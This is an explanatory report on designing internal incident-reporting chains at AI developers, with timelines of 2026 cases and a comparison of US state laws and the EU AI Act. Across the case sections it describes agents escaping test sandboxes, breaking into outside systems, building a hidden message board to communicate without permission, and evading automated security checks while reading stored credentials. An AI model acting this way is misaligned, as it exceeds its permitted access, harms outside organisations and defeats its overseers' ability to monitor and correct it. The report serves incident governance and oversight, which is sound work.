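# Mandatory internal incident reporting chains at AI developers: design, redundancy, enforcement and costs

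## What an internal reporting chain is

An internal reporting chain is the route that a report of an incident takes through a company. It runs from the first person or monitor to detect the incident to a central body, and from there to a regulator where the law requires it. The central body is the team or officer that receives every report, classifies it and decides whether to notify anyone outside the company. A chain is mandatory when the company's rules require staff to report incidents and supervisors to pass the reports on.

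Nuclear power, civil aviation and healthcare have long used this kind of incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes established regimes in six more American industries, including pharmaceuticals, pesticides, rail and dams. Banks and child-protection services also require particular staff to report their suspicions.

Incident reporting became a pressing issue for AI companies in 2026, when agents under test at several frontier developers broke into the systems of outside organisations. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The relevant laws use computing power or revenue to determine which developers they cover. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue,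 according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (GovAI, 2026) notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

The word "incident" has no settled meaning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several AI regulations and finds that none defines the general term. Wei and Heim use a broad working definition, and a broad one suits a company's internal rules: an incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure of the safeguards around it, caused harm or could have done so. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A reportable incident is one that the company must report by law, which US state laws call a "critical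 safety incident" and the EU AI Act calls a "serious incident". Most incidents in the broad sense will never be reportable, so someone has to identify the ones that are.

### An invented incident, link by link

Suppose that a frontier developer is testing an AI agent, a model equipped with software tools so that it can carry out a long task by itself. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no intended route to the internet, and its task is to find faults in a piece of code. At ten on a Tuesday morning an engineer reads the log of the overnight run and sees that the agent opened a connection to a server outside the company. She can find no instruction that told it to. She does not know whose server it is, what the agent sent or fetched, or whether other runs did the same. (The case and the company's internal deadlines are invented. The legal deadlines are real.)

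The event appears to be a "control incident", which *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If the firewall had stopped the connection at the last moment, the agencies might have called it a "control near-miss", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Wei and Heim's definition makes the event a near miss until somebody discovers damage, whereas the agencies count it as an incident once a control is breached, so a company that uses both definitions will file the same event under two headings.

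The engineer is the first link in the chain. She has a duty to report, meaning that a staff member who learns of a possible incident must report it, and her company gives her one hour to do so. She needs only to suspect an incident. She sends her supervisor the time, the run and the line in the log, and she leaves the logs unaltered. She does not have to establish that the action was "uninstructed". The agencies exclude actions that an attacker prompted, for example by planting text for the agent to read, and she could hardly rule that out in an hour.

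Her supervisor is the second link and has a forwarding duty, which obliges anyone who receives a report to pass it on, whatever they think of its merit. He has until two in the afternoon to do so. If he has seen a dozen stray connections that turned out to be badly configured test machines, he may say so in a covering note, but he must still forward the report.

The central body begins with triage, a first sorting of reports by urgency and by whether they may be reportable. By Tuesday evening its staff want to know whether the agent is still running, whose server it reached and whether anyone is in danger. The next stage is investigation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a real example. News of a possible incident can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. An internal plan sets out how to judge whether the event qualifies as a safety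 incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams then look for the event's root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also analyses whether any law requires it to report the event.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a lab's employees report through an internal chat platform and staff decide how intensively to investigate. Moderate-severity alerts from the lab's monitoring software go to dedicated safety and security teams. The first link in the chain may therefore be a program, in which case the duty to report starts with whoever reads the alert.

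The last link in the chain is between the company and the regulator. The legal deadline for reporting runs from an event called the clock start. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* says that California gives a company 15 days once it discovers a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident occurred or knows facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. If what the engineer knew on Tuesday morning counts as the company's knowledge, the time her message spends in the supervisor's inbox counts towards the 72 hours.

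The company also may not have to report to the regulator at all. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. The other requires that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's duty to report therefore depends on whether anyone was hurt, whether the agent hid the connection and how dangerous its conduct was, none of which the engineer knew when she wrote her message.

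### Three duties that people confuse

The engineer's duty to report, the supervisor's duty to forward and the company's duty to notify differ in who owes them, to whom, and what knowledge triggers them. The engineer and supervisor owe their duties to the employer under its own rules, while the company owes its duty to the state under statute.

A common mistake is to give staff the legal definition as their own trigger for reporting. A rule that told the engineer to report "critical safety incidents" would require her to judge deception and catastrophic risk from one line in a log. Arnold and Llerena raise the same objection to the statutes, that often nobody can tell whether an event involved deception or signals greater danger without more information, which reports exist to provide. Whether or not a narrow trigger suits the company, giving one to staff keeps information from the people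 who have to apply the legal definition.

Under a forwarding duty, a supervisor who receives an incident report must pass it on without first deciding whether it matters. Employers want supervisors to filter information on most matters, but incident reports are an exception because a supervisor usually sees a single event, while the central body can compare it with others. For example, five teams might each report one stray connection that looks like a misconfiguration, and the central body could see that there were five.

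The third confusion is to assume that fulfilling one duty fulfills another. An engineer who tells her supervisor about an incident has fulfilled her own duty, but the company has not yet notified anyone outside. A company can also meet every legal deadline for the incidents its central body knows about while its staff withhold reports of others.

At least one developer's public documents are much firmer about the third duty than about the other two. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI "asks" staff to raise safety concerns, but only those that discussion and collaboration are not resolving. Managers are "expected" to escalate promptly, with no time limit. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to notifying the authorities of reportable incidents within the required deadlines. The comparison is a little unfair, since the policy covers all kinds of concerns, including gaps in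 testing and weak safeguards, and OpenAI's internal incident plan may contain stricter duties than the framework's outline of it shows. Still, an engineer who read only the policy could reasonably conclude that reporting the stray connection was optional.

### Whistleblowing and voluntary reporting

Whistleblowing is the voluntary disclosure of wrongdoing or danger, often outside the normal chain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing within an organisation. The engineer's message is different because it accuses nobody, follows the ordinary route and is required by a rule. It would be whistleblowing if she later wrote to the state attorney general because the central body had suppressed the matter. OpenAI's policy, for example,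 allows staff to go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

An internal reporting chain and whistleblowing can support each other. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers outside evaluators working inside a developer, proposes that significant concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if they are particularly serious or unresolved, and in exceptional cases to government. It keeps whistleblowing as a separate protection, particularly for cases where no outside route exists or the agreed process fails. Legal protection also differs between the two. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), US states do not consistently protect speech that is part of a person's job, so an engineer who is required to report may have weaker protection than a colleague who reports voluntarily.

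Voluntary reporting is harder to distinguish from mandatory reporting because the distinction applies both to reporting outside a company and to reporting within it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the terms for external reporting. Under mandatory reporting, organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, while under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups are allowed and encouraged to do so. Internal reporting can also be mandatory or voluntary, regardless of which applies to the company's external reporting.

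The procedure that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is voluntary at both levels, for employees reporting inside the company and for the company reporting outside it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee "may" flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, and that staff whom reviewers overrule can go to senior leadership. OpenAI has voluntarily committed to publishing within six business days when a case is ready and within twelve when it needs a minor investigation. A reporting law makes the outer level mandatory for the incidents it covers, but employand internal reporting by employees remains voluntary. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare led to missing incidents and to data that analysts could not compare. That finding concerns reports to outside bodies, so it is only suggestive about what employees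 tell their own employer.

### Why binding the company is not enough

Regulators generally direct reporting rules at the company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting obligation it examined requires a single actor to report on what it controls, as when a provider reports on its own model. The deadlines run from that actor's knowledge of the incident: discovery in California, reasonable belief in New York, and awareness under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes it.

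But a company knows things only through its people and its monitors. If the engineer closes the log and says nothing, the central body has no facts on which to form a reasonable belief, and the regulator will probably hear nothing. The legal duty to notify can therefore bring the regulator only what the first two duties bring to the central body. It may even give a company a reason to keep that body uninformed. Arnold and Llerena see a similar incentive in risk assessment, where a company has reason to skip an assessment or do it badly if only the assessment can trigger a duty to report and it has no minimum standard to meet.

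Regulators can also learn of incidents from outsiders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected the July 2026 breach of its systems and disclosed it five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. New York will accept reports of suspected incidents from the public. These routes depend on an outsider noticing the incident, so they would not have helped with an agent that accessed a stranger's server and left no visible trace.

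### Four ways a chain fails

A chain can fail because nobody notices the incident, because nobody reports it, because someone in the middle holds the report, or because the centre does not act. These failures can look the same from outside, since in each case the regulator may hear nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps works nine times in ten and that failures are independent. The chance that an incident gets all the way through is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the chain loses about a third of incidents. Perfect monitoring alone would raise the figure only to 0.73. Redundant reporting, in which the same incident is meant to reach the central body through more than one person or route, helps at the middle steps, where one person's silence would otherwise stop the report. Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster on the same incidents, the chain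 loses less than a third of incidents, but a second route also recovers fewer.

An incident goes unnoticed when nobody reads the log or when the monitor does not record outgoing connections. Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed 2026 incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story. Requiring staff to report incidents cannot fix this, because nobody yet knows there is an incident to report.

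An incident can go unreported even when nobody is hiding anything. The engineer may see the connection, take it for a bug, correct the firewall rule and move on, assuming that one of the two colleagues who read the same log has mentioned it.

The report stalls partway up the chain when the supervisor decides to wait until he understands it better. He may be acting conscientiously, since he does not want to trouble the central body with a false alarm. He asks for another look at the logs, the engineer moves to a different project, and by Friday her message is forty places down his inbox. She believes, correctly, that she has reported the incident.

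A reporting chain can fail because the central body receives a report and does not act on it. According to the Times, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the workers said that no additional security protocols followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes security reports and concerns seriously. The case is an imperfect fit because the emails concerned a weakness in safeguards before any incident, and the executives may not have been acting as a central body in the sense used here. But the employees had told people with the power to act about the problem, so a stricter duty to report would have added nothing.

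## Timing each link: how incidents of 2026 reached governments

A company or a later inquiry can find the slow link in a reporting chain by listing when each person, tool or inbox received news of an incident. Most of the evidence is already in message timestamps, alert logs and the dates on internal documents.

Let t₀ be the moment of the incident, t₁ the moment when somebody first recognises it, and t₂ to tₙ the moments when each later recipient gets the news. In the invented case of the stray connection, t₀ falls somewhere in the overnight run, t₁ is ten on Tuesday morning, and t₂ is when the engineer's message arrives in her supervisor's inbox. The total delay is the sum of the links:

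(t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + … + (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) = tₙ − t₀

Each middle date is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the total. A mistake about a middle date therefore moves days between neighbouring links without changing the total. This matters because outsiders usually know the dates at the two ends of a chain (the breach and the email announcing it) much better than they know t₁. Where nobody can establish a date, it is sensible to record the earliest and latest possible dates and do the calculation with both.

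News of an incident can also reach recipients by different routes, so the total delay should be calculated separately for each one. A prime minister's office and a cyber agency may hear days apart. The map should include people who received the news and did nothing, since finding them is often the reason for drawing it. All times should be in one time zone, because a mismatch could affect whether a 72-hour deadline appears to have been met.

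The method is biased because only incidents that reach the end of the chain have a tₙ. Incidents that somebody buried or never noticed are missing from the sample, so the timed incidents will make a chain look better than it is.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident is better documented than most AI incidents because on 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response, which Information Age arranged into a timeline. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, which puts the breach on 19 June. Several news reports date it to 18 June because it was still late morning on the 18th in San Francisco.

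| Link | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recognises the breach | 19 June, about 4–5am | 12 August at the latest | at most 54 days |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August at the latest | 10 September, 2.42am | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | 10 September, 2.42am | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35½ hours |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 11 September, 2.12pm | 15 September, 5.26pm | just over 4 days |
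| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 15 September, 5.26pm | 19 September | about 4 days |

The three intervals total 92 days (54 + 29 + 9). For the first 83 days, nobody in the Australian government knew anything had happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age.

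*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition of a reportable incident. If a reporting law had covered the breach, and discovery on 12 August had started the clock, California's 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI wrote. Meeting these deadlines would have cut the total from 92 days to 78 or 66, respectively. Neither deadline could have shortened the 54 days before discovery or the 9 days after the email. These totals also overstate the benefit of the American laws, because the notice would have gone to a state authority in the US, where somebody would have had to think of telling Canberra.

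These calculations all use 12 August, the latest possible date of discovery. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by then, and somebody may have recognised it well before. Press accounts conflict on the date. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government it had spotted the activity in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives mid-August in one paragraph and July in another.

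A plausible earliest date for the discovery is 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training incidents after that attack came to light. If OpenAI found it on 20 July, detection took 31 days and notification took 52, and a 72-hour deadline would have saved 49 days instead of 26. The two links are about equal if discovery came at the very end of July. Given OpenAI's statement about August, detection was probably the longer link, but the margin could be anything from a day or two to 25 days. Only OpenAI can supply the discovery date, which is needed to work out how much a legal deadline would have helped.

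### Nine days inside the government

The Australian half of the chain was much faster, although it stalled for some of the same reasons.

OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, reports that staff check that inbox only once a day. The email waited 35½ hours, so a daily check appears to have missed it. It opened by announcing "a security vulnerability" and recommended that the responsible team investigate and consider changes, so someone sorting tip-offs could easily have taken it at first glance for an ordinary bug report from the public. The email also explained that an OpenAI model had found and used the flaw, read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server.

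After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency's cybersecurity team began checking whether the flaw was real, and Garrett McDonald, its chief information security officer, gave other technology executives an early warning. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with the help of its penetration testers. It escalated the incident, rated its impact as "low", told the Signals Directorate at 5.26pm and took the portal offline at 6pm. The flaw had stayed open for more than five days after OpenAI's email, and for 88 days after the agent first used it.

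McDonald briefed the minister's advisers on Thursday, at what was meant to be a regular catch-up. On Friday morning one of the minister's staff emailed him a news story about OpenAI's new timetable for publishing incidents and asked whether it would cover the Medicare breach. McDonald later texted that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. The Prime Minister's office heard the next day. The order of events suggests that fear of publicity led officials to pass the news further up, though the correspondence does not prove it.

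Australia's AI Safety Institute, set up early in 2026, was also among the last to hear. On Saturday afternoon, someone in the minister's office texted McDonald to ask whether his agency had brought the institute in. He replied that it hadn't, because it had first focused on verification and mitigation, and offered to get back to the institute the following week. The minister's office suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted him soon afterwards.

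The "low" rating was defensible as a measure of what the agent took, since there was no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. But the event was important because nobody had told the agent to break in, which a scale based on lost data apparently did not account for. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, later called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. An agency that escalates incidents by technical severity will escalate this kind of event slowly, even if every official does the job properly.

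OpenAI's first email about the breach offered a briefing. Gallagher, the minister responsible, told reporters that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical meeting with the company on 22 September, twelve days after that email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

### OpenAI's explanations

Kwon gave the inquiry two reasons for the delay, each covering a different part of the timeline. The first was that OpenAI wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the affected organisations, which accounts for the 29 days. The conscientious supervisor in the invented case reasoned the same way, but here a whole company did so. OpenAI's spokespeople had earlier described the gap as time spent validating and investigating.

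Kwon also gave a reason for the choice of inbox. Staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, he said in testimony reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is a convincing explanation of why nobody called a minister, but a less convincing one of why staff chose that address. Australia's main technical counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), had already shown its interest by publishing a notice about OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face breach on 24 July, 35 days after the Medicare breach. The directorate learned of the Medicare breach from Services Australia, 53 days after publishing that notice.

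Neither reason shows how the 29 days were spent. The news presumably passed from the reviewer who found the agent's activity through a security team, some lawyers and somebody with authority to approve the message before it reached the person who sent the email. Outsiders cannot measure how long each step took. Kwon's reported answers also do not include the date when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard of the breach. Altman spoke to Albanese by telephone shortly before the public announcement.

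OpenAI told the inquiry that it has changed how it detects incidents and how it notifies others. It now notifies an affected party even when it does not fully understand what happened, and follows up with regular updates, which in effect applies a forwarding duty to the outermost link. Kwon also promised to use "all the right channels", so that reports reach several parts of a government. The company monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. It is also searching its test records back to November 2025 for other breaches, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

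Kwon offered one case as evidence that this works. About a week before he testified, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Reports of his testimony don't make clear whether the 48 hours run from the hack itself or from when OpenAI noticed it. If they run from the hack, the delay fell from at least 83 days in the Medicare case to at most two. If they run from when OpenAI noticed, the fair comparison is with the 29 days. Either way, this is a single example, which OpenAI chose while trying to placate the committee.

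There are reasons for caution about both early notice and real-time monitoring, the two halves of the new practice. Early notice leaves more work to the recipient. Services Australia needed five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had spent at least four weeks investigating, and a less detailed email might have taken longer to confirm. It would still have arrived weeks earlier, so this is a reason to send updates rather than to wait. Real-time monitoring relies on signals that may be getting weaker. OpenAI's tests of Astra, its newer model, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). The search back to November 2025 could well turn up breaches that are most of a year old, and in those cases the first link will already have taken months, however quickly OpenAI then sends the email.

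### Hugging Face, May to July

No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach before the review found it. In the Hugging Face attack, however, people at OpenAI knew parts of what had happened for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main events, and press reports describe some of the handovers of information.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to an improvised message board, which agents were using to communicate without permission. The team also saw agents reaching the internet, which should not have been possible. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked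 out an internal service, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. They repaired the service, which unintentionally wiped the board, and testing resumed.

By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data, according to Fortune (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, adds that the company made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were no longer valid. OpenAI notified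 Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

The last link took about a day, which is very good. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and went public within five days of the first break-in to its servers, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents. The serious delay came earlier in the chain. More than seven weeks passed between the late-May sighting and 20 July, during which at least two groups of staff knew about the message board. When somebody finally opened a formal incident on 5 July, what those staff knew did not reach the people in charge of it. The May observation, a June alert and a July outage would have looked very different if someone had seen them together.

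OpenAI's summary leaves unclear whether the team in May kept the sighting to itself or reported it to somebody who did not pass it on. A duty to report would address the first case, and a duty to forward reports would address the second. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in August it was still reviewing its detection and response practices. The June case is clearer: the tool worked and people read its output, but they decided only what to do about one evaluation. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has since planned for staff to hear of problems within 30 minutes. That would have made little difference on 27 June unless the on-call staff had also been obliged to tell somebody else.

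Governments came into this chain late and by several routes. The Signals Directorate's notice appeared three days after OpenAI's public statement. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of August, in the same week as the company's technical report. Other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents.

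OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it did because of the Hugging Face attack, which first came to public notice because Hugging Face was monitoring its own servers. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the 54-day Medicare timeline might have been much longer.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest was between 91 and 120 days old when the public heard. AFP reports that Anthropic discovered the breaches itself, but it did not know of them when they happened, so detection was the link that failed. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's admission, which suggests that the admission prompted Anthropic to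 check its logs, although the dates alone cannot prove it. Dividing the 91 to 120 days between the links would require knowing when Anthropic recognised each breach and when the affected organisation heard of it.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected any such activity. He also testified that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This commitment to notify covers only the time after detection, so Anthropic could have kept it in the three cases from the spring and still left a victim uninformed for three months.

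Meta's case is broadly similar. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. DT Next reports that Meta did not know at the time, so detection failed there too, at least at first. Timing the chain would require knowing when the test took place, when Meta learned of the hacking and when the victims did.

Google's delay came at the other end of the chain, in telling the public. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and according to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to disclose this, doing so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not specify whether the two months began with the hack, the lab's discovery of it or the day the lab told Google, and who was responsible for the delay depends on which it was. The public disclosure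 also doesn't establish when the three hacked companies heard, or whether any government did. A test by an outside lab adds another organisation to the chain, with its own logs and its own reasons to wait. Unless the lab shares its timestamps along with its findings, Google can time only the steps after the lab's message arrives.

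## Working out what a regulator must be told, and by when

Whether any of these delays broke a reporting law depends on what the agent did, whether its model was on the market, and whose knowledge of the incident started the reporting period. The central body must answer these questions under several laws, because a large American developer that sells in Europe will soon be subject to at least four.

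California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 cover companies that train the largest models. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and its Commitment 9 deals with incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it has to show compliance by other means. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, rather than the models they run on.

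The table's entries for the state laws and Article 55 follow METR's summary. The entries for Article 73 draw on the Act and on the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Article 55 and the Code | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
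| What is reportable | Critical safety incidents | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and widespread infringements |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | "Without undue delay". Under the Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
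| Clock start | Discovery | Determination that an incident occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | METR's summary names no trigger | Awareness | Awareness, plus a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Similar | Similar | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Same as Article 55 |
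| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| Demands inside the company | A process for staff to raise concerns; notice of whistleblower rights | A more detailed safety framework than California's | Yearly outside audit; notice of whistleblower rights | Tracking incidents and keeping records for five years; resources for the people who oversee risk | Investigation, risk assessment and corrective action after a report |

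Article 73 applies from the same dates as the high-risk rules it depends on. The EU postponed those rules in 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Article 73 applies to a frontier developer only if it sells a high-risk system itself.

Incident reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, those in New York to the Department of Financial Services, and those in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. European reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A single incident could therefore require four filings with different deadlines.

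The reports also differ in detail. Arnold and Llerena say that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The Code requires root causes, the chain of events and corrective measures, with an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A central body that has gathered only what California requires will still have most of the work to do for its report to the EU.

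### The duty falls on the company

None of these laws requires an individual employee to report an incident. But if an engineer notices a stray connection and says nothing, her silence may lead the company to break a reporting law. In California and Illinois, staff responsible for managing risk may go to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. SB 53 also requires a way to raise concerns inside the company, including anonymously.

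California could enforce an internal reporting duty if the developer published it in its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks and makes the commitments in them legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promised that staff would report possible incidents within an hour, the state could fine the company when they missed that deadline. Staff would still owe the duty only to their employer. Unfortunately, the risk of a fine gives the company's lawyers a good reason to keep firm deadlines in internal documents instead, where missing one carries no fine.

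Illinois' audit has a similar limit. From 2028, an outside auditor will assess each large developer's internal controls and check whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor might well notice a weak reporting chain, but would have trouble calling it a violation if the framework didn't require a stronger one.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state laws

Three kinds of critical safety incident require harm: death or injury from a loss of control, death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. All three kinds are easy to rule out for the July attack, which caused no reported injuries and limited financial harm.

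That leaves deception of the developer, which has several elements. Arnold and Llerena analyzed them within days of OpenAI's announcement, but facts published in August change parts of that analysis.

They could not tell whether the agents had used deceptive techniques, because public reports did not cover whether the agents had tried to hide. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, while making less effort to avoid humans. The statutes cover deception of the developer, so evading Hugging Face's checks is irrelevant here, but evading OpenAI's is some evidence of deception. A defence lawyer could still argue that evading an automated check does not deceive anyone.

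The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents left a sandbox that was supposed to be closed, gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A court would very likely find that this element is met.

The conduct must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, because nobody designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. But if the behaviour is described more broadly, as "exploiting software", the test was designed to elicit it.

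The hardest element to meet is that the conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena observe that most improvements in capability raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions, and that this breach was far from causing mass casualties. OpenAI would probably have the stronger case on this element. The breach did involve two of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 lists, autonomous cyberattacks and AI systems that evade their developers' control, but the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies to those risks too.

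Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53.

### The same breach in Brussels

The AI Act has a different definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention deception or the developer's controls.

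The Hugging Face breach is most likely to count as a serious incident under the heading of harm to property. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. It is unclear whether copying code and forcing a company to rebuild servers is "serious harm to property", and Fischer and Presta doubt that it is. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which suggests that its drafters expected such reports.

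OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 covers only models on the market. The company says the main driver of the attack was an internal research model that it never released. But Arnold and Llerena report that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If Sol was on sale in Europe in July, this defence covers only part of the attack.

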